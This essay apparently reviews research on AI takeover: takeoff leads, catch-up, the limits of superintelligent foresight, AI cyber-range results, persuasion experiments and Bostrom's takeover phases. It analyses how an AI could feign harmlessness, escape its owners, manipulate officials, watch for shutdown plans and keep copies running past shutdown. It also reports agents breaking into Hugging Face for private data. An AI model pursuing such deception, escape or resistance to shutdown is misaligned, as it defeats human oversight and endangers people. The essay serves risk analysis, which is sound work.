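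A commenter objected that a project wouldn't need to outproduce the whole world, only to overpower its armies, and that it could steal instead of earning. Christiano replied that a thousandfold rise would still leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, so a suddenly rich AI company was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize everyone else's. He did think a small company could become dominant if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, because a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might then own 90 percent of what mattered.

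His figure for productivity depends on the starting budget. A company that spends $100 billion a year needs a hundredfold rise in productivity to reach $10 trillion, while his small team would have needed a 10,000-fold rise. The amount of AI labour matters too. With millions of expert-level AI researchers, a leading company could do more AI research than all the human researchers in the world. It would no longer depend on outsiders for most new ideas, which was the main reason to expect it to grow only as fast as everyone else. But a rival with similar chips and a model four months older could also run millions of AI researchers. The relevant comparison is then between the first few AI projects, and the size of the world economy will not help the second one for most purposes.

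### Kokotajlo's case for a decisive lead in a slow takeoff

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff. Many people who expect a slow takeoff disagree, because they think several projects would improve together and coalitions would hold the leader in check. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's description of the future as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that one project or AI would get the ability to take over at more than 30 percent.

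His argument started from military history. In chess, a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 percent of the time. He argued that if countries had similar ratings for war, then several times in the past 300 years the strongest country would have been rated at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. Naval history offers some support. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought a single ship of each new type could have beaten all the older ones combined. He said he was no historian. His examples are also about battles, which are easier to win than control of the whole world.

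If a 30-year lead was enough for a decisive strategic advantage at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, then a lead of 3 years should be enough at 10 times that pace, and a lead of about four months at 100 times. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

He then explained how a project could keep such a lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Suppose all the other projects publish 90 ideas a year between them. The leader finds 10 a year and the runner-up finds 8, and both keep theirs secret. After five years the leader can use 500 ideas and the runner-up 490. The leader's advantage grows by two ideas a year, even though it finds only about a tenth of the new ideas.

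Kokotajlo expected an AI company to be able to keep its research secret because AI would speed up research but not the ways ideas escape. Spies and leakers would still be people working at about the usual human pace, and investors would still tolerate years of losses, as DeepMind's parent company was doing at the time. England had tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed when spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise, but an AI company has far fewer potential leaks to prevent than a national economy. He also thought a coalition of rivals would struggle to share AI research as easily as countries trade with each other, because the research depended on a few gifted people talking face to face.

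In his scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead and is six months ahead by the middle of the takeoff. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, so at the lower speeds the lead would fall short of his 30-year benchmark.

### The mistake in the argument

Kokotajlo later added a note to the essay saying that he had made a big mistake by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

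The leader in the example is 10 ideas ahead after five years, but the runner-up gains 98 ideas a year and needs only about five weeks to reach the leader's current position. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the runner-up needs less than four days to gain the same 10 ideas. The lead in ideas can keep growing while the lead in time shrinks, because most of the ideas that speed up the leader also speed up everyone else.

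Keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold acceleration would be about as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one at the old pace. No country managed that during the Industrial Revolution.

A decisive lead is still possible in a slow takeoff despite the mistake. The identical projects in the table share nothing, and the leader stays four months ahead however fast they go. At a hundred times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, four months would equal about 33 years of progress at that era's pace, just above Kokotajlo's benchmark. At ten times the pace, they would equal a little over three. So the outcome depends heavily on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret research and how much from ideas its rivals can also use. A company whose AI did a third of the world's useful AI research, and published none of it, would rely far more on its own secret research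 than any company did in 2019.

### How followers catch up

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the easiest followers to measure. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of them have been four months behind the best closed models on average, with a gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

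Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

The leading closed companies were closer to one another. In the same data, the best scores that spring were 159.4 for OpenAI, 156.6 for Google, 156.2 for Anthropic and 155.1 for Meta. A four-point difference corresponds to less than a doubling of efficiency under Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, and the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the order is unclear.

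These figures cover only models that outsiders could test, so they leave out whatever the leaders were using internally, which matters most for an intelligence explosion. Benchmark scores may also make followers look closer than they are, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests without making it equally good at other work. Still, nothing in the public record suggests that any company was years ahead.

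Followers keep up partly by getting ideas from published papers and from new hires who worked at other companies. They can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. This requires access to the better model, which the leader often sells. Rivals who buy access can also use the leader's AI for their own research.

Theft could close the gap faster than any of these. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project but still tested its first bomb four years after the United States, because it had to build the industry to make one. A thief who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. In the singular case in the table, a theft that left the rival one month behind instead of four would cut the ratio at month 17 from 17 to about 3.

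Bostrom expects copying to be slower. According to *Superintelligence 7*, which discusses his chapter, he argued that even a project that closely monitored the leader might take months to change its approach. One reader asked why a government with the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another answered that the government might not realise in time that its own approach was losing, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers. These delays are plausible, but probably shorter when the rival already trains similar models on similar chips, as the leading companies do now.

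### How a leader could stay ahead

The simplest way to keep a lead is to stop releasing the best model. Rivals then can't distil it or use it in their research, and may not know how good it is. Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies to do this. Kokotajlo likewise imagined the leading companies "going quiet" early in the takeoff.

A company that doesn't sell its best model gives up revenue that could have bought chips, and a rival that does sell may overtake it. Grace observes that a lone inventor of writing would probably have been wrong to keep it secret to seize power, even though writing must have looked like an excellent way to speed up further inventions. An AI company is in a better position to benefit from secrecy because it can use its product to improve the product. If this feedback is strong, a few months of internal research may be worth more than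 the lost sales; otherwise, the company will probably have to sell.

Automating the research would make secrets easier to keep. Today hundreds of people at a company may know how its best model works, and any of them could leave. AI systems doing the research wouldn't take jobs elsewhere, and a company that relied on them could limit the important details to a few trusted employees. Bostrom lists AI's help with loyalty problems among the things that could widen a leader's advantage. But an AI with aims of its own would be a new kind of insider threat, with more access than any spy.

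A government could also end a company's lead by taking over the company. Bostrom expects powerful states to monitor or control AI projects if they see an intelligence explosion coming, but he thinks they might fail to notice, and that a small project designed to be secret from the start would be hard to trace. The leading projects currently need huge data centres, so they cannot keep their existence secret. After a takeover, the state would have both the lead and an army, so it would be much better placed than the company to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

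Foreign governments that noticed the leader's progress might try to slow it down. *Superintelligence Strategy*, as summarised in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, argues that countries which believe a rival is about to gain total superiority have a strong reason to sabotage its AI projects first, through cyberattacks or even physical attacks. Current data centres are vulnerable to both. The leader therefore has to hide how close it is to total superiority, protect its computers, or act before anyone can stop it.

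A short lead adds to the pressure to act. If a government or an AI believed that it could win now and that its closest rival would catch up in four months, waiting would risk losing the chance for good. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* therefore predicts that anyone willing to take over will use the first method that looks good enough. Some methods, such as a hidden force of drones, also work only while they are secret, so their owner can't gain anything by threatening to use them and has to attack.

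## How much a superintelligence could know

To pick the right moment to act, a government or an AI would have to know how far behind its rivals were, what weapons they had hidden and whether anyone suspected its plans. People who expect a sudden takeover often assume that a superintelligence would know such things. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for AI Impacts, questions the assumption that a superintelligence's powers would be practically unlimited.

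The idea that a superintelligence would know almost everything combines three claims: that it could access nearly everything anyone has recorded, that it could infer most of the rest from those records, and that it could predict what would happen next. For example, an AI might read all the email of a general whose loyalty would decide a coup, and infer that he despises his president, but still have no idea whether he would refuse an order on the day.

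### Records an AI could reach

Much of what governments and companies know is public or for sale. Scientific papers, patents, court files and company accounts are on the internet. Brokers sell location histories from phones, and satellite companies sell pictures of almost any place on Earth. An AI with money could buy these and compare them with one another far more thoroughly than a human staff has time to.

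Phones, cars, doorbells and street cameras record a great deal of daily life that nobody meant to write down, though each device's owner usually sees only a small part of it. Customers of a widely used AI also give it contracts, source code, medical questions and complaints about their bosses. An AI with access to those conversations could learn from them without breaking into any other system.

Some knowledge has never been recorded. Two ministers may agree on something during a walk. An experienced technician may hear that a machine is about to fail without being able to explain how they know. People often haven't decided what they will do. Armies and intelligence services also keep some important records on paper or on computers with no outside connection. An AI could get some of this information by asking, bribing or deceiving the people who know it, but that is slow, and any of them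 might report the AI.

Reading everything would take a lot of computing power, but not an impossible amount. If eight billion people each speak 15,000 words a day, they produce about 1.6 × 10^14 tokens daily. At the 10^13 tokens a day that Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI, the company could process about a sixteenth of all human speech, if microphones recorded it and the company used its chips for nothing else.

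### Breaking into protected networks

The biggest change in 2026 concerns records that people try to protect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures AI's ability to reach such records by testing models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to carry it out. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

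A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* from May. Ten attempts per version are too few to tell whether that improvement was luck. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No model had previously solved that range, which is built around industrial equipment. On a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI estimated in November that the length of cyber task a model could complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every eight months. In February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

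AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates a company doing secret commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, protects its internal traffic, and runs software that monitors its computers for attacks. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted route to success. AISI told the models to take administrative control of the research section and gave them no further guidance.

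On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. The table takes run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
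|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range were below 78 percent, it would have had at most about a 5 percent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. At its median cost, an attacker could make one attempt on each of 10,000 networks for $1.7 million.

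Most real networks, however, could be harder to attack than this one. Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a standard Windows protection that didn't work properly in the simulation. A mistake in the setup gave the models access to internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

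Other differences make real networks easier targets. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organisations on computer security, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But he saw no evidence in the test that a model could evade a capable security team.

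Tests on real software and hardware also suggest that the best-protected systems are still out of reach. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, up from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 17 percent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

According to Chan and colleagues, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for private information, so existing systems will sometimes go after real records they have no permission to read. People discovered that intrusion, but an AI planning a takeover might need to read its opponents' files for months without anyone noticing, which is much harder than getting in once.

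Human attackers are using AI too. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, but worked faster, more persistently and at lower cost.

The same skill can help defenders. AISI used several leading models to search a test copy of its own research platform for faults for two weeks, and its staff fixed several real ones. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027, because they have been four to six months behind. An AI that was months ahead of all others could read a great deal before most defenders had an equally good tool. Defenders could close many of the gaps later, but they couldn't get back what the AI had already copied.

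A superintelligence could probably reach most of the records that ordinary organisations keep on networked computers, and it might reach many of the best-guarded ones. It would have much more trouble with anything kept offline or in people's heads, which includes a good share of what armies most want to hide.

### Yudkowsky's alien message

The AI would have to work out whatever it couldn't read. Yudkowsky argues in his story *That Alien Message* that a very intelligent mind could infer far more from a little data than people expect. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as in ours. One night, the stars begin to flicker, one per second, in a pattern of bright and dim. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when Earth has received 4,194,304 bits, or roughly half a megabyte.

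In the ten years before the next message, scientists work out that the bits form a grid and narrow the explanations down to two. The grid may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may be the starting state of a cellular automaton, a program that updates a grid of cells by fixed rules. The first 128 bits of the second message settle the question, because they fit small movements of the same objects and don't fit the predictions of any leading automaton theory. By the fifth message, the scientists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

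The senders turn out to be slow, rather stupid aliens who are running humanity as a simulation. The humans learn the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, read their physics papers and use their laboratories to start building tiny machines. The takeover lasts three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity. In the story, the humans stand for an AI and the aliens for us.

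Yudkowsky argues that people make very poor use of their evidence. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still favour Newton's theory. The theoretical limit is high. On average, each bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so *n* bits can single out one possibility among at most 2^*n*. Twenty bits are enough for a million possibilities. The first message alone has enough bits that the number of possibilities it could distinguish is more than a million digits long.

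Yudkowsky's model of an ideal reasoner is Solomonoff induction, a procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight, and adjusts the weights as evidence comes in. No real system could do this, because it would take infinite computing power. Yudkowsky uses it to show how much better than human scientists a reasoner could be, but we can't infer from it how much of that improvement a machine with a finite number of chips could achieve.

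The humans in the story also have far more time than anyone should expect an AI to have. They fit half a billion years of thinking into three days, so they think roughly 60 billion times as fast as the aliens. Davidson and Houlden's simulation of an intelligence explosion starts with AI researchers that think 30 times as fast as people, so each would get the equivalent of 90 days in those three. Running many copies would add much more work. The 20 million AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' central estimate would do about 240,000 years of work in three days, but they would still have to do steps that depend on one another in sequence.

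### Theories that fit the same data

More bits help only if the competing theories lead one to expect different bits. Bayes' rule for comparing two theories is

*new odds = old odds × P(data | theory 1) / P(data | theory 2)*

If both theories make the data equally likely, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however long the system thinks.

The video of the falling apple contains practically no evidence for either Newton's theory or general relativity over the other. Their predictions for the fall differ by less than one part in a billion, or about a nanometre over a two-metre drop, and a single webcam pixel would cover a few millimetres. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim, which was only that the reasoner would be considering general relativity, but an AI trying to build something has to know which theory is true.

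Even in the story, a civilisation full of Einsteins works for ten years and still has two theories that it can't choose between without new data. The scientists then have to make a major revision to their physics when the third message arrives. They only have to wait for the next message, whereas real scientists often have to run an experiment to get new data.

Suppose an AI planning a coup needs to predict whether a general would fire on a crowd if ordered to. It has recordings of a thousand exercises in which he obeyed every order. He may have obeyed because he is an obedient man, or because he knew they were only exercises. Both explanations fit every recording, so another thousand wouldn't help. A private letter or his conduct in an earlier crisis might. If no such evidence exists, the AI can find out only when the coup has begun and someone gives him the order.

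A better reasoner would need fewer experiments, perhaps far fewer. Finding the right explanation among a million equally likely ones would take about half a million tests on average if each test ruled out one explanation, but only 20 if each ruled out half. Old records may also contain a decisive result that nobody has noticed. Someone would still have to run the 20 tests, though, and slow physical tests would delay any new technology that depended on them.

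Yudkowsky is probably right that scientists leave most of the information in their data unused. A superintelligence should therefore make large gains wherever there are plenty of data and competing theories to explain them. It might also become very good at reading people, because it could learn from millions of similar cases. It would be much less reliable on questions with few precedents, such as how a government would respond to an ultimatum from a machine.

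### Chaos and the length of a forecast

A superintelligence with the right theory may still be unable to predict what happens next. Heninger and Johnson base their case on chaos, in which a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially into a large one about the future. After about ten days, for example, the best weather simulations are worse than guesses based on past records of the local climate.

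If an error starts at *ε₀* and doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it is

*ε(t) = ε₀ × 2^(t/d)*

The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size *E*, which takes

*t = d × log₂(E/ε₀)*

Better measurement extends a forecast only slightly, because the forecast's range grows with the logarithm of the precision. If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days, and measuring a million times more precisely adds about 40. The gain is even smaller for real weather, because errors in small features such as individual clouds double much faster than errors in large ones.

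In pinball, the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, according to a figure in *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to the chaos argument. Measuring the position a billion times more precisely would therefore let us predict only about 13 more bounces. Quantum mechanics also makes some uncertainty at the scale of atoms unavoidable, and Heninger and Johnson note that chaos can amplify it to a visible size surprisingly quickly.

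Averages are often predictable even when single events aren't. For example, we can predict that London will get more rain than Cairo next year, but not whether it will rain in London on a particular day. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns of this kind that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, however, the averages also change unpredictably.

They also report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI to control a person precisely over the long term. It is still unknown whether chaos in neurons affects behaviour that much. Manipulation doesn't need such precision, however. Confidence tricksters, for example, make a living without being able to predict reliably what any one victim will do.

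An AI trying to manipulate officials has much better odds if any official will do than if it needs particular ones. If it has an independent 10 percent chance of winning over each official and needs only one, approaching 30 gives it a 96 percent chance of succeeding. If it needs five particular officials, its chance is one in 100,000. Approaching all 30 also carries a risk, because about 27 of them would turn down a strange request and some might mention it.

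### Hard calculations and opponents who roll dice

Some questions have a definite answer that takes too long to compute. A plan with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10^30 versions. A computer that checked 10^18 of them per second would need 40,000 years to check them all, and a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more choices in the same time. Planners rarely need the best version, though, and a clever method can often find a good one without checking many.

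Codebreaking leaves less room for error, because an almost correct key is useless. Nobody knows a practical way to break the best modern ciphers by calculation, though nobody has proved that none exists. Someone who steals the key can also read the messages without breaking the cipher.

Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. If a commander chooses one of ten roads for a convoy by rolling a ten-sided die, an attacker who can watch only one road will meet the convoy 10 percent of the time, however intelligent the attacker is. With the resources to watch eight roads, the attacker will meet it 80 percent of the time. The commander needs the die because people are bad at choosing randomly in their heads. The die no longer helps if the attacker can read the message announcing the route.

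An opponent that suspects an AI is reading its messages can send false ones, build decoys or move equipment under cover. Missile submarines can stay hidden at sea for months. A superintelligence would be better than people at spotting fakes, but an opponent with a good AI of its own could use it to test which fakes look real. The superintelligence's advantage would therefore depend on how far ahead it was of the opponent's AI.

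### Steering instead of forecasting

The main reply to the argument from chaos is that an AI could gain control by correcting errors as they arise, much as a driver steers a drifting car back on course without forecasting every gust of wind. A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, argues that an AI asked for plans would produce ones that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* likewise accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that those limits would stop it from outsmarting humanity and taking over.

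Suppose an AI's plan goes off course in such a way that the error doubles every two days if nobody corrects it. If each correction removes a fraction *c* of the error and the AI makes one every *m* days, the error shrinks over time as long as

*(1 − c) × 2^(m/2) < 1*

A daily correction has to remove only about 30 percent of the error, a weekly one more than 91 percent, and one every 30 days more than 99.99 percent. Frequent corrections can therefore make up for poor foresight, and a system with millions of copies could make them very often for many things at once.

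An AI can correct its mistakes only if it notices them, has the means to fix them, and survives them. These conditions are much more likely to hold during a slow build-up of influence than during a surprise attack. An AI that spent years making itself useful to governments could drop an approach that wasn't working and try another, but one that tried to seize power in a day would have to get most of its predictions right the first time. Each correction is also an action that somebody might notice.

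### The knowledge that domination would take

Cortés conquered Mexico despite knowing very little about it when he landed, so conquest doesn't require anything close to omniscience. He needed to learn enough about the Aztec Empire's enemies to recruit them, and the empire knew even less about Spain. An AI, or the people commanding one, would similarly need to know more than their opponents about the few things that decided the outcome.

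A superintelligence would need the most complete knowledge if it tried to win by force against opponents who could strike back. Suppose an attacker has to disable 100 targets at once, and a single survivor could retaliate disastrously. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of locating each target, independently of the others, its chance of locating all of them is only 37 percent. To raise that to 99 percent, it would need a 99.99 percent chance of locating each one. A few records kept offline, or a few targets moved at the last minute, could ruin such a plan.

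Gaining control through people's dependence on AI would require much less knowledge. If governments and companies relied on one system for advice, programming and planning, they would give it most of the information it needed while using it. It could learn who opposed it and what persuaded them, and correct its mistakes over months. Above all, it would have to know whether anyone was about to shut it down. People planning a shutdown could hide their plans from the system by meeting in person and writing nothing on a computer, but they would do this only if they already suspected it was watching them.

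## How it could gain money, machines and force

An AI that had read every secret on its opponents' computers would still need a way to use what it knew. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on what he calls *cognitive superpowers*, lists the six skills he says would help most in taking over the world: intelligence amplification (making itself smarter), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI wouldn't need all six from the start, because one that was good enough at AI research might use that skill to gain the others.

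Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what everyone else in the world can do combined. An AI that broke into computers better than any person wouldn't have the hacking superpower if the world's security teams, using their own AI, could still keep it out. It could also lose a superpower if others caught up.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity made people far more powerful. Davis replies, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligence might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse. The comparison is a little unfair, since elephants can't write or trade, and an AI trained on human text would start with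 much of what people have learned. But Davis is right that intelligence brings power only to something that can act on its plans.

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases:

| Phase | What happens | What it assumes | Physical means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-criticality | Researchers build an AI that helps more and more with its own improvement | People can build such a system | Chips that the owners provide |
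| Recursive self-improvement | The AI does most of the work and gains the superpowers it lacked | The feedback is strong, and skill at AI research leads to other skills | The same chips, and perhaps more |
| Covert preparation | The AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be harmless and escapes if it has to | Nobody sees through it | Computers elsewhere, if it escapes, and whatever the plan requires |
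| Overt implementation | The AI carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset | The plan works against all opposition | Weapons, and machines that can run without people |

An AI that killed everyone would also kill the workers who run the power stations and replace its broken chips, so it could keep running only if machines could do all this work. Until then, it would have to keep people alive and working, by deceiving them, forcing them or having some of them on its side.

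### Money and computing power

An AI with internet access could start earning money within hours by writing software or doing other remote work under a false name. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, note that about half of the world's output, roughly $50 trillion a year, goes to human labour, and that AI able to do most of that work might eventually earn a similar share. They expect much lower revenues at first, because companies take time to fit AI into their work, though investors might provide money in advance. A company could raise that money openly, but an AI in hiding would have to persuade investors without revealing what it was.

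Some commenters on *Superintelligence 8* feared an AI that traded shares so well that it came to own much of the world's wealth. If it began with a million dollars and earned 1 percent every trading day, its money would grow twelvefold in a year and reach a trillion dollars after about five and a half years. It would probably stall long before that, because large orders move prices against whoever places them, and people stop trading with someone who always wins. Another commenter thought the world would close the stock markets, or make buyers turn up in person, before it let one trader become so dominant. Money in a bank also depends on other people agreeing to honour it, and a government can freeze it in a day.

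Money would be most useful to an AI for getting chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a system that needed as much computation as a human brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of ten thousand. With a thousandth of that company's chips, an AI that had escaped its owners could run between a thousand and ten million copies.

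The AI would struggle to get many more chips than that, however rich it was. New chip factories take years to build, so in the short run a new buyer can get chips only by outbidding others. An unknown customer who tried to buy a large part of the world's supply would attract a lot of attention.

The owners of the machines can also switch them off. Chan and colleagues worry that AI agents might keep running outside their operators' systems, in networks that are hard to contain. Such a network would have to keep replacing the machines that owners found and shut down. If it lost 20 percent of them every month, it would have to add 25 percent to what remained to stay the same size. Anyone who caught one copy would also know what to look for, so the worst losses would probably come all at once.

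An AI that its owners run on purpose doesn't have to hide, and they may find it expensive to stop. If banks, hospitals and ministries all relied on one system, a government might hesitate to switch it off for a month over a suspicion that nobody could prove.

### What AI persuasion can achieve

People could supply most of what an AI lacked, including physical labor, signatures and passwords. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) tested how well AI can persuade people in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

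In three of the experiments, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or human persuader. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of persuader they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers gave the human experts strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters, four of them world champions, also chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid preparation.

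The AI moved ratings by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The table shows how the human persuaders compared.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
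| Elite debaters after training against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent in the human groups.

The AI seems to have beaten the trained debaters mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. Groups that made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The AI's lead might therefore shrink in a meeting or on the telephone, where anyone would need about two minutes to say 294 words.

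In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The fourth experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation.

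Changing a stranger's opinion is much easier than getting an institution to obey. The participants had chosen to take part in online studies and risked at most a pound. An officer whom an AI asks to join a coup risks prison, and can talk it over with colleagues he has known for years. Institutions also divide decisions among several people. One official signs an order, another releases the money, a third can refuse to carry it out, and a court can cancel it. A minister who suddenly gives strange orders may be removed from office.

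Persuasion could matter much more where only a few people vote. Suppose each of nine committee members has an independent 30 percent chance of backing a proposal, and an AI raises this to 43 percent. The chance of a majority rises from 10 percent to 33 percent. This assumes that the study's 13-point effect applies to votes, which nobody has shown. Members may change their minds a few months later, but they can't undo an irreversible decision.

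To keep people obedient, the AI would have to keep talking to them, as an assistant that officials consult every day could do. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that supply persuasive AI could also gain influence by deciding which positions it will argue for, even if all sides have equal access to it.

### Designing, testing and building weapons

An AI could also try to gain force by inventing weapons its opponents lack. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. But experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time.

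AI would save the most time on work that consists of thinking. Suppose people would need ten years for a new weapon: four to design it, three to test it and three to build it in large numbers. If AI cut the design to a day, the weapon would still take six years. If testing took twelve three-month rounds and better simulations made eight unnecessary, the total would fall to four years. Automated factories could shorten the last stage, but building them would also take time.

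*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that a weapon that works in tests can still fail in the field. An army also has to integrate it with everything else it uses. The delay also depends on the materials. A cyberweapon needs only a computer, a biological weapon needs a laboratory, and a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium. This affects who could use a superintelligence to seize power. An employee who controlled one for a few hours might have time to launch a cyberattack, but not to build an army of drones.

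The same essay predicts that an early superintelligence would begin with weapons people can already imagine, because those are easier to develop than weapons based on unknown science. Its example is H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. If this is right, governments could prepare for many of the likely weapons, although an AI might still build them much sooner than expected.

An attacker using a biological weapon may not need a factory. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses copy themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. A small group might therefore be able to cause a catastrophe long before it could rule anyone.

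### The industrial explosion

An AI or its owners would need factories and machines to outproduce their opponents. Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect this *industrial explosion* to start after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but manufacturing the first million robots of a new type would take years.

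Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones' cameras and telling each one what to do next. They estimate that more productive workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again, for a combined gain of about tenfold. *The industrial explosion*, in the version posted on an internet forum, estimates that this would take a few years. The tenfold gain looks optimistic for industries such as steel, where better advice to workers would add little to the output of a furnace already running near capacity.

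In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and factories and robots can make more factories and robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how quickly this robot industry could double. The first starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about half as much value as its buildings and machines were worth. If all that output went into new buildings and machines, their total value would double in two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.

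The other method estimates how long a robot would take to earn the cost of building it. A robot that matched a very good worker and ran day and night could do work worth about $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Accounting for the need to build new factories lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human labour shorten it to about one. These figures are rough, and in one place Davidson and Hadshar give a few years instead.

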